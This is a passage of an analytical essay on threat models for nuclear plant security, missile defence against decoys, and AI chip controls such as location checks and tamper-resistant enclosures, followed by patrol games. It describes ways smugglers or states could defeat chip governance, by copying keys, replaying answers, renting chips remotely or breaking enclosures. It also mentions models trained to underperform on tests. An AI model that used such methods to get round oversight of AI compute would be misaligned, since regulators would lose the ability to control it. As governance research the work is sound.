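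The words "cyber attack" presumably cover an attack by an AI, but an engineer can't tell from them how capable the AI would be. The IAEA's model statement has entries for the attackers' software tools, expertise and persistence. Filling them in for attackers with AI would require forecasting what AI systems will be able to do over the life of the plant.

On 23 June 2026 the NRC proposed a major revision of its security rules. According to its press release, the revision would replace prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework. The chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said in the release that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The NRC issued a draft guide on cybersecurity for power reactors with the proposal. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), it also presents the changes as a way to reduce regulatory burden. The Union of Concerned Scientists,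 an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that they would let owners greatly weaken their defences to save money. As in the 2003 dispute, cost and threat are difficult to separate.

### When nobody has attacked the technology before

The NRC's analysts had very little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants, so they relied on attacks against other targets and judged how relevant each one was. For example, they asked whether attackers had used a weapon against a place as well protected as a nuclear plant or against an easier target, such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels seized in 2002. They could at least study how many people terrorist groups had sent and what weapons they had carried.

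Analysts writing a threat model for a decisive technology would have less evidence to work from, because nobody would have attacked it before. Its adversaries might also include states and AIs, which are much more capable than the groups in a design basis threat. The IAEA recommends considering capabilities that attackers could credibly have but haven't yet demonstrated. It also suggests designing new plants to withstand stronger attackers than the current assessment describes, since later upgrades can be costly. Both recommendations would matter more for a decisive technology. Analysts could start from physical limits, such as how much electricity or material an adversary could obtain, instead of from past attacks.

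Nuclear regulators can also correct their mistakes. The IAEA suggests reviewing threat assessments every 12 to 18 months, and plants can add barriers when the threat changes. In missile defence, adversaries may respond to such improvements by redesigning their forces. A decisive technology may not get an upgrade after its first failure, because that failure could let someone complete the dangerous AI project the technology was supposed to prevent.

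Developers would therefore have to find more of the weaknesses through mock attacks before anyone relied on the technology. Human teams could stage these attacks without teaching the designing AI anything about people, but they may be poor substitutes for a hostile AI that is better at engineering. A second AI could play the attacker more convincingly, but if it also had to model the defenders' beliefs, the developers would have built the kind of system they were trying to avoid and would have to keep it under control during the tests.

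## Why decoys make missile defence hard to specify

A state that wants to get past a missile defence has more freedom than attackers at a nuclear plant, who have to cross the ground around it. The state can study the defence for years and then change its missiles. The United States has spent more than $400 billion since 1957 on defences against ballistic missiles, mostly long-range ones. According to the American Physical Society's report *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), none of them has proved effective against a realistic attack. The hardest part has been telling warheads from decoys.

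### Why a balloon can keep up with a warhead

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. Its rockets burn for the first three to five minutes, known as the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, the midcourse phase, before it falls through the atmosphere in about a minute. The system that now protects the United States, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, tries to hit the warhead while it coasts. Satellites and radars track the missile, and an interceptor rocket launched from Alaska or California releases a 1.4-metre-long "kill vehicle", which steers into the warhead's path to destroy the warhead by colliding with it.

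The midcourse phase gives the defence the most time, but it also suits decoys. Gravity accelerates heavy and light objects equally, so in a vacuum a foil balloon released next to a warhead stays next to it. Air would separate them, because at a given speed it pushes back with the same force on objects of the same size and shape. A balloon of the warhead's size and shape but a hundredth of its mass would slow down a hundred times as fast. This physical limit applies to every attacker who uses light decoys. But the atmosphere strips the decoys away only in the last ten seconds or so before the explosion. A defence that waits for this has to station its interceptors close to the target, and can protect only a city or a military base.

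In space, the defence has to find a warhead about a metre long in a cloud that also contains the spent rocket stage, debris and perhaps decoys, a task engineers call discrimination. The kill vehicle's own sensor detects the objects only as points of light until a few seconds before impact. Even without good copies of the warhead, the attacker can make all the objects look different from one another, or disguise the warhead, so that the defence doesn't know what to look for.

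### Judging what an attacker could build

The US government specified a limited threat when it planned the present system. Kadish (2000), the general who ran the programme, described its task as defending all fifty states against a limited attack with "unsophisticated countermeasures" by countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq. "Unsophisticated" is a judgement about the attackers' skill, and somebody has to work out which decoys it covers before an engineer can do much with it.

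*Countermeasures* (2000), a joint study by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT, assessed the planned US missile defence against countermeasures an attacker could build. A member of its panel of eleven independent physicists and engineers explains the method in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*. Because a country may develop weapons unobserved, analysts have to assess what it could build with its technical skill. The panel assumed that a country able to build a long-range missile would be about as good at building countermeasures. It then used basic physics and published information to work out how the defence would cope with three specific countermeasures, assuming it had every sensor and interceptor planned for 2010 or later. The panel concluded that the system would be ineffective even against limited attacks by new missile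 states, and that these states could have their countermeasures ready before the first, much weaker version of the defence was ready.

The panel did most of this by searching for the worst case, which didn't require knowing what anyone in Pyongyang wanted. The assumption about skill is easier to dispute, because a decoy has to work in space, and a country that has rarely tested its missiles can't be sure that it will. The American Physical Society grants that lookalike decoys might need flight tests, but thinks an attacker could adequately test a disguise for the warhead secretly on the ground. US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile states would probably have countermeasures by the time they tested their missiles, and that Russia and China would probably be willing to sell them the technology. In June 2024 North Korea tested what it claimed was a missile with three warheads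 and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests that the test failed. So far, the evidence that North Korea wants such countermeasures is stronger than the evidence that it can make them work on an ICBM.

The 2025 report examined what it would take to stop one North Korean ICBM, or ten launched in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It simplified the problem by excluding Russia, China and any missile with multiple warheads or a manoeuvring warhead. Even so, it rated current defences as poor and expected them to remain poor throughout that period.

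*No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (Breaking Defense, 2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the study's first edition. The Pentagon's testing office has since found that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures", provided it can use its complete planned network of sensors. That network now includes a new radar in Alaska built to distinguish warheads from decoys, and the next interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which will probably be better at using data from other sensors in flight. The American Physical Society acknowledges these improvements but doesn't think they solve the discrimination problem. The Alaska radar, for instance, uses a longer wavelength than the radars an earlier National Academies study recommended, so it resolves less detail.

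The testing office and the physicists could both be right, because they assume different attackers. Their disagreement is largely about the threat model, which the agency that builds the defence has had a lot of control over. GAO found in 2018 that the agency had developed its own threat models for its simulations, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency hadn't validated them.

### What eleven hits in twenty tests show

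Between 1999 and the 2025 report, the system hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests, or 55 per cent. If every shot had that chance and failures were independent, two interceptors would stop a warhead about 80 per cent of the time, and four would stop it 96 per cent of the time. If ten warheads were launched, firing two interceptors at each would stop all ten 10 per cent of the time, and firing four at each would stop them all 66 per cent of the time.

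Interceptors may not fail independently. A decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the next three. Firing more interceptors helps against random faults, such as a bad valve, but not against a design flaw they all share.

The tests provide very little evidence about decoys. As of 2021, none had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. Some had included decoys, but these were much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background when the kill vehicle approached. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and none used several missiles at once. The tests therefore show that the kill vehicle can often hit an object whose appearance engineers know in advance.

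Harder tests would be more informative, but the American Physical Society points out that the agency has reasons to avoid them. A test costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency also regards its tests as a way to show other countries that their missiles are losing their value. A public failure would suggest the opposite. In 2010 a panel of scientific advisers recommended that outside laboratories play the attacker by supplying "Red Team challenges".

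Supporters of missile defence can point to better results in April 2024, when Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and Israel and the United States probably intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. This was a success because the missiles carried ordinary explosives and the few that got through did little damage. Stopping 80 per cent of nuclear missiles could still mean losing several cities.

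### What a decoy costs the defender

Ten missiles with one warhead and nine indistinguishable decoys each would put 100 objects into space. If the defender fires two interceptors at each object, it needs 200. The current interceptors cost about $70 million each, so the bill is $14 billion. It grows with the number of decoys:

| Decoys per warhead | Objects | Interceptors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
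| 0 | 10 | 20 | $1.4 billion |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | $7 billion |
| 9 | 100 | 200 | $14 billion |
| 19 | 200 | 400 | $28 billion |

The United States has 44 interceptors. At two shots per object, that is enough for 22 objects, or two missiles with ten decoys each. Two shots is optimistic, since the American Physical Society expects the system to fire four or five at each object, which would at least double every cost in the table.

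For every extra decoy, the defender must buy two more interceptors, which together cost $140 million. The attacker pays for a light object, possibly a coated balloon, and for the work of making it convincing. If this costs less than $140 million per decoy, the attacker can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can counter them.

Better discrimination changes this more than cheaper interceptors would. If sensors could rule out eight of every nine decoys, the 100 objects would shrink to 20, and 40 interceptors would be enough. An extra decoy would then cost the defender about $16 million on average. But the sensors mustn't rule out any warheads. If they mistook a warhead for a decoy 5 per cent of the time, there would be a 40 per cent chance that the defender would leave at least one of the ten warheads untargeted.

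### Golden Dome

The defence could avoid decoys by hitting the missile during the boost phase, before it releases them. The interceptor has to be close to the launch, and if the missile is launched from a large country, that could mean putting interceptors in orbit. In the January 2025 executive order that started the programme now called Golden Dome, President Trump asked for such interceptors as part of a defence against every kind of missile attack from any adversary.

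The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had little information from the Pentagon, so it worked from the order and estimated the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of that is for the interceptors in orbit, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. CBO estimated that engaging ten ICBMs launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites, each costing $22 million and lasting five years. If the number of satellites grows in proportion to the number of missiles, an eleventh missile would require 780 more, at a cost of about $17 billion before replacements. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) quotes CBO's warning that even the full system couldn't completely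 counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion and objects that CBO isn't pricing the system he is building. In September 2026 he gave the first public account of that system's purpose, saying it will prioritise defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", where decapitation means a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a first stage that connects existing defences by 2028 and a second that adds new technology by 2035. This threat is much narrower than the one in the executive order, and presumably much cheaper to defend against.

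Twelve contractors have passed a first round of ground tests for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein has told lawmakers that he won't produce them if they can't be made affordable, and has suggested midcourse interceptors as one alternative (MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*). Switching to midcourse interceptors would bring back the decoy problem. Congress may not fund the plan anyway. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that the extra $18 billion Trump had requested for 2027 was unlikely to pass, and Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that Guetlein warned the effort would probably end if it received no additional money.

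### A requirement that names no countermeasure

Officials faced the same problem in the 1980s, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete. His arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, proposed a test for it in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, titled "On the Road to a More Stable Peace" (State Department, *Editorial Note*). A defence had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin" (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). A survivable defence can withstand an attack on itself. The cost condition means that overwhelming the defence must cost the Soviets more than maintaining it costs the United States, according to a press clipping in the Reagan Library (2025).

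Nitze's criteria look ideal for a restricted designer. They mention no decoys or missiles, so they don't go out of date when the adversary invents something new. They also allow for an adversary who responds after the defence is in place, since he may respond as often as he likes as long as every round costs him more than it costs the defender. The cost condition can be written as:

There is a design such that, for every response that would defeat it, the defender can restore protection for less than the response costs.

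This requirement has the same "exists, for all, exists" form as the game of vaccinating a network against an attacker, so it is generally harder to check than an ordinary robustness requirement.

Reagan adopted the cost condition as policy that May. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disliked it, according to *SDI Briefing*, a 1987 White House memo by Tobey and Steiner. A new defence needs satellites, radars and command centres before it can stop anything, so comparing the price of one interceptor with that of one warhead leaves out a large fixed cost. Including that cost can also mislead. The next US interceptor will cost about $18 billion for 31, or some $580 million each, but this includes development, so a thirty-second would cost much less. Tobey and Steiner thought Weinberger had a limited but legitimate point. They agreed on a compromise that kept the condition but removed specific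 cost comparisons from policy guidance. That may have been good politics, but neither a person nor an AI can check a cost condition without comparing costs.

### Finding the adversary's cheapest response

To show that a defence passes Nitze's test, somebody has to find the cheapest way to defeat it. In 1985 people disagreed widely about how much that would cost. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cites a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 per cent as much as the defence. It treats this claim as extreme and argues that costs no longer count against the programme. The Soviet source had an obvious interest in making the defence look futile, and the Heritage Foundation was arguing for the programme.

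The 1987 memo shows how easily officials can miss a cheap response. The Pentagon wanted about 220 satellites and had to explain how they would survive an attack. The criterion covered every possible attack, but the Pentagon's half-page answer was that the Soviet Union had only 32 anti-missile interceptors and 20 anti-satellite interceptors to use against the satellites. Tobey and Steiner objected that this ignored ballistic missiles, which the Soviets could reprogram to attack satellites, as well as reloads for the interceptors and a large laser.

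A restricted designer might do much better here. The satellites' orbits and the range of Soviet missiles are physical facts, and a thorough worst-case search through existing hardware should find the missiles the Pentagon left out. The AI could also calculate how heavy a decoy has to be, how it would look to a given radar and what its materials cost.

A restricted designer would still need to know what a decoy costs the particular adversary. A country that already has a good design may pay little more than the cost of materials for another decoy. A country without a design must also pay for research and flight tests, or buy the design. Estimating these costs takes intelligence about the country's engineers and suppliers. Analysts can avoid most of that with a cruder assumption, such as that every adversary knows as much as the best one and pays only for materials and manufacture. Under that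 assumption, a midcourse defence that can't recognise decoys would almost certainly fail Nitze's test. A restricted designer could report this useful result without modelling anybody, but the result might lead the government to reject a defence that would have worked against North Korea for ten years.

Even a defence that passes the test can lose to an adversary who is willing to spend more. If restoring protection costs half as much as the adversary's response, an adversary who spends $30 billion forces the defender to spend $15 billion, and a defender willing to spend only $10 billion loses. The American Physical Society writes that the advantage depends on the resources each side will commit as well as on relative costs. The US Defense Intelligence Agency links North Korea's pursuit of nuclear weapons to its fear of American military intentions, and a government that thinks its survival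 is at stake may keep spending even when the defender can respond for far less. Reagan's directive instead assumed that unfavourable costs would give an adversary "a powerful incentive not to respond with additional offensive arms". Judging whether they would requires predicting the adversary's behaviour, which worst-case search can't do. The threat model could instead assume that the adversary spends everything it can afford. This might be workable for North Korea, but Russia or China could spend so much that probably no defence would pass.

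Adversaries also respond to what they fear a defence might do. New weapons take a decade or more to develop, so military planners have to guess what they will face in 20 years, and they tend to assume the worst. China and Russia are doing their own worst-case planning against the American defence. American interceptors meant for North Korea could in theory be used against Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike, and China now appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. Russia has announced a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, neither of which passes through space, where the midcourse interceptors work.

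The American Physical Society notes that a missile defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but starts to affect the arms race immediately. A restricted designer could calculate whether a proposed shield would stop today's arsenals, but it couldn't estimate how much those arsenals would grow in response to the shield's announcement. People would have to make that estimate before deciding whether to build the shield.

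## How AI chips could prove their location and resist tampering

A state could study restrictions built into its AI chips more closely than a rival's missile defence, which it has to study from outside, because it would own the chips, keep them in its own buildings and be free to take a few apart. Chip controls are still one of the more concrete ideas for restraining dangerous AI projects, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

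### What the controls are meant to do

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty that depends on such chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

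An H100 working at half its top speed does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen would need two years to do 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need 12 days. The limit gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year, so after two years, two chips could do what takes 16 today. This is one reason their treaty also restricts research on AI algorithms.

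Some other plans cover only new chips, which will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues object that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 20,000 old chips stay hidden, they can train the same model whether the monitored stock is 5 million or 50 million. They also don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding chips back. Remote monitoring doesn't solve this either, because the owner of a hidden chip can refuse to install the monitoring software.

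Export controls have a narrower aim. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which smugglers evade through other countries. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips. Even knowing when a chip has left Malaysia would help enforce the controls.

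### What a fast reply proves

Grunewald describes a check that uses "landmark servers", trusted computers at known places:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 300t kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 150t kilometres away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive earlier. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and the slower speed of light in glass fibre also delay it, which loosens the bound but doesn't make it wrong.

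Suppose the approved data centre is near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore. A reply would take about 3 milliseconds through a straight fibre, and might take 7 over a real network. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Any reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and mainland China, which is farther away.

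A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A 20-millisecond reply could come from Hainan, or from Kuala Lumpur when the network is slow, so the regulator has to decide how many such replies to accept before sending an inspector. Adding landmark servers near the approved site helps, because replies from chips that are actually there then arrive faster.

The distance limit is reliable only if the server sends a fresh number each time. Otherwise, the owner could record the chip's answers and replay them. The server also shouldn't subtract an allowance for the time the chip needs to calculate the signature. If it subtracts 4 milliseconds and someone cuts the calculation to 1 millisecond, the chip can be 450 kilometres farther away than the result suggests.

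The check also depends on the secret key still being inside the chip, which physics doesn't guarantee. Someone who copied the key to an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer from there while the chip worked in China, because the check locates only the key. The speed of light is the same for every adversary, but the difficulty of extracting a key from a chip depends on the adversary's tools, skill and time.

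Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips would pass every check. The US Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some check of this kind for exported AI chips. According to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

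The text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the government one year to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be a signal check, an on-site audit, or a company's certification that it still has its chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could certainly do it (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026)). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

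Nvidia has software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported this when installation was still going to be optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, and would visit customers after delivery to check whether the chips were still there. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a provider that refuses.

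The bill's requirement is vague. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described layperson, quotes the version that the committee approved in March. That version requires reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. This ties the standard to what industry can do, and an engineer can't tell from it whether the mechanism has to withstand a smuggler with basic tools or one with a laboratory.

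Rehman also objects that audits only have to be "periodic", so an owner who knows the date can move things around before the auditors arrive. This seems right, and random visits would be an easy fix. The timetable is also slow. If the government decides stronger mechanisms are needed, they might not be compulsory until about four years after the bill becomes law.

Under the bill, a chip in the wrong country would be detected but not switched off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, which would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating.

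### Keeping the key in the chip

Engineers can protect a key by ensuring that a break-in leaves traces or by making the device react to one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reviews both methods for AI chips.

It is enough for tampering to leave traces if inspectors can visit and the owner is afraid of getting caught. The seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use would be fairly easy to adapt for chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 sealed chips and has opened 1,000 of them. Inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one opened chip. If the country has opened only 100, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but badly when only a few chips have been opened. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every opened seal they examine. If they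 miss half of them, the 95 per cent chance falls to 78 per cent.

A device that reacts to tampering needs sensors. Its enclosure might contain a fine mesh of conductors and a circuit that erases the key when it detects any change in the mesh's electrical properties. A battery keeps this working if someone cuts the power. The timing rule for nuclear sites applies here, since the erasure has to finish before the intruder's tools reach the key. Another method doesn't store the key but calculates it from tiny irregularities in the enclosure wall, so cutting the wall changes the result. This needs no battery, but the calculation may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within about a millisecond.

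A chip without its key can no longer produce believable claims, but it can still compute, which may be enough for a government that has openly left the treaty. To prevent further use, the chip would have to destroy itself, for instance by burning out thousands of microscopic fuses. Each false alarm would then destroy a working chip. If each of 100,000 chips has one false alarm in a thousand years on average, the owners lose about 100 chips a year, worth about $3 million.

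AI chips are hard to seal. A recent chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant through. The chips also break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Sealing a whole rack with a few spare chips would make repairs less urgent, but an intruder would then have to open only one enclosure to reach every chip in the rack.

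Buyers of secure devices rarely write such requirements themselves. They can name a level in a standard such as FIPS 140-3, which the US government uses for equipment that holds cryptographic keys. Level 1 requires no special physical protection. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible traces, and Level 3 that the device erase its keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires the device to detect penetration from any direction and withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures. As with a design basis threat, somebody has to judge the likely attacker, but the engineer needs only the list of requirements. Another standard, Common Criteria, measures the attacker's effort more directly. Its evaluators score an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes, and the score determines which attackers the product is rated as resisting.

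A restricted designer could work from either standard, but like the bounds on AES, the scores cover only known attacks. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers did break an older IBM device. The makers of the four devices say little about how they work, so outsiders can't check much. The lack of public breaks is therefore weak evidence that a hostile state couldn't open one, and Petrie and Aarne think states probably can.

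### A second computer in the enclosure

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, the subject of a series of reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. The processor could certify that a training run took fewer than 10²⁴ operations without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run until several governments approved. It would block the chip if the owner didn't install an authorised update every three months or so.

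Governments would have to trust a processor that a rival may have helped to design. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest putting three processors from different makers in each enclosure and letting them vote, so that one corrupt processor can't approve anything by itself. This requires extra hardware, but nobody has to guess which maker is corrupt.

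Their threat models differ mainly in the adversary's resources and how many chips it has to break. A company that wants to evade its own government's rules has to keep the secret among a few trusted employees, and can tamper only with as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. The group could be larger, since dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state that secretly violates a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and may have planted a subtle flaw when it took part in the design. A state that openly withdraws from the treaty could have thousands of experts look for an attack, then use whatever works on all its chips. A thief who only wants to copy a model may need to break just one chip.

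An enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough against the first two adversaries, if inspections continue. Against the state that withdraws, it has to disable the chip, and against the thief it mustn't fail even once. Designers therefore can't meet a requirement for "tamper-proof" chips until they know which of these adversaries it covers.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They say that reliably testing a model's abilities is a very difficult open problem when its developer has trained it to do badly on the test. Even a perfect guarantee processor couldn't determine whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system wants to repair or exploit them.

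Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI projects. If a manufacturer had started when the reports came out in April 2025, this would happen between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding the mechanism to existing chips might take two to four years, but an attacker could probably separate it from the chip more easily.

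### How much a state would spend

A state can buy spare chips and practise breaking into them for years. Suppose, using made-up figures, that it costs $1 billion to develop a reliable way into the enclosure and $2,000 to use it on each chip. Breaking into one chip would cost just over $1 billion, but breaking into 100,000 would cost $1.2 billion, or $12,000 each, which is less than half the price of an H100. Giving every chip its own key prevents one stolen key from opening the rest, but the attacker can still use the same method on all of them. Petrie and Aarne say that the real cost per device is difficult to estimate.

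Petrie and colleagues argue that a FlexHEG doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it costs most actors more than they would gain. Applying this standard requires an estimate of that gain. They mention a simple model in which a treaty is stable if a state that breaks it has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that follows, governments think that uncoordinated AI development has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and they don't value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

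A rough calculation gives about the same boundary. If the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, then breaking the treaty is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, practically the same as keeping it. If a government values winning at 2 instead, breaking the treaty is worth 1.35. How secure the enclosure needs to be therefore depends on how much a few leaders believe winning is worth.

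Much of the remaining work suits a restricted designer. It could choose where to put the landmark servers by searching the map for forbidden sites from which a chip could still answer in time. It could write the protocol and prove that no reply can arrive early without the key. It could fit the mesh around the cooling, or reduce the computing power needed to encrypt all traffic between linked chips, which Petrie and Aarne put at roughly 3 per cent of an H100's total. It could also attack its own enclosures, although the developers would have to guard the results.

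For that last task, people could tell the AI to assume that the owner has the full design, a thousand spare chips, every tool on the market and ten years. Ten years is a guess at how long a government would keep trying, and it may be too short, because Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last for decades if necessary. The AI may also report that it can find no enclosure that meets the requirement, in which case the negotiators would know that they have to rely on inspections.

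### Unregistered chips and hidden data centres

An unregistered chip never receives a challenge, much as an undeclared warhead never reaches the inspectors. The coalition has one advantage over warhead inspectors, because AI chips come from a small number of factories whose records it can compare with the register. But those records would have to be extremely good. If 1 per cent of 5 million chips were unaccounted for, 50,000 would be missing. Some would probably be scrap, but 50,000 working H100s in one place could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours.

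A thousand H100s are hard to detect by their heat, because they draw roughly 1 megawatt with their cooling, no more than many ordinary factories use. A data centre a hundred times as large would be much easier to spot. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous. As a result, a forbidden project can be small enough to hide. A higher limit would be easier to verify, but it would also allow more dangerous training.

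They would look for hidden chips by combining data on electricity use with intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, but that this may change once governments see what advanced AI could do for them. A state that can make its own chips can also evade these controls, though more slowly, by starting to produce chips without the guarantee processor.

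*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long a country would need to make its own AI chips or build a data centre as an open question. A restricted designer could help with the engineering side, for example by working out the shortest time in which anyone could equip a chip factory from scratch. It couldn't estimate how likely it is that a government has already started building one, or how many of the engineers would keep it secret.

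## Whether modelling the adversary helps, tested in patrol games and Go

Inspectors looking for a hidden chip factory would do better if they could predict where a government would put it. The benefit of such a prediction is hard to measure in real inspections, but researchers can measure it in games, where dozens of people attack the same defence. In patrol games, they have compared defenders that predict the attacker's choice with defenders that don't. In the board game Go, the defender is an AI that works out its opponent's replies before every move, yet people have learned to beat it with a simple trick.

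### Guarding two terminals

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender moves first by deciding how often to guard each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, for instance by watching the site for months, and then chooses one target to attack. He doesn't know where the guards will be that day.

Suppose the police can guard one of two airport terminals each day. An attack on the large terminal would get more publicity, and stopping an attacker there would endanger more bystanders. The two sides score the possible outcomes like this:

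| Target attacked | Attacker's score | Police's score |
|---|---|---|
| Large terminal, unguarded | 6 | −8 |
| Large terminal, guarded | −4 | 2 |
| Small terminal, unguarded | 4 | −2 |
| Small terminal, guarded | −6 | 8 |

If the police guard the large terminal on 60 per cent of days, an attacker averages 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 there and 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 at the small terminal, so he has no reason to prefer either. The police average 2 if he attacks the small terminal and −2 if he attacks the large one, so they would rather he attacked the small one. If they guard the large terminal very slightly more often, an attacker who always maximises his score will choose the small one, and the police will average almost 2, which is the best they can do against such an attacker.

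But if the attacker overlooks the tiny difference and chooses the large terminal, he loses almost nothing while the police lose 4 points. The police could avoid this risk by guarding the large terminal 80 per cent of the time, which gives them an average of 0 whichever terminal he attacks. Worst-case search would find this second plan without using the attacker's scores, but the police would give up the 2 points they might have had.

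Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, propose a compromise called MATCH. It plans for an attacker who maximises his score but limits the damage if he doesn't. For every target other than his best one, the patrol has to satisfy

police's loss if he switches to it ≤ β × attacker's loss if he switches to it.

With β = 1, the police can't lose more from the attacker's mistakes than he does. Under MATCH, they would then guard the large terminal 70 per cent of the time. Both sides average 1 if he attacks the small terminal and −1 if he attacks the large one, so each side loses 2 points if he chooses the large one. Setting β to 0 gives the worst-case plan, and a very large β gives the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

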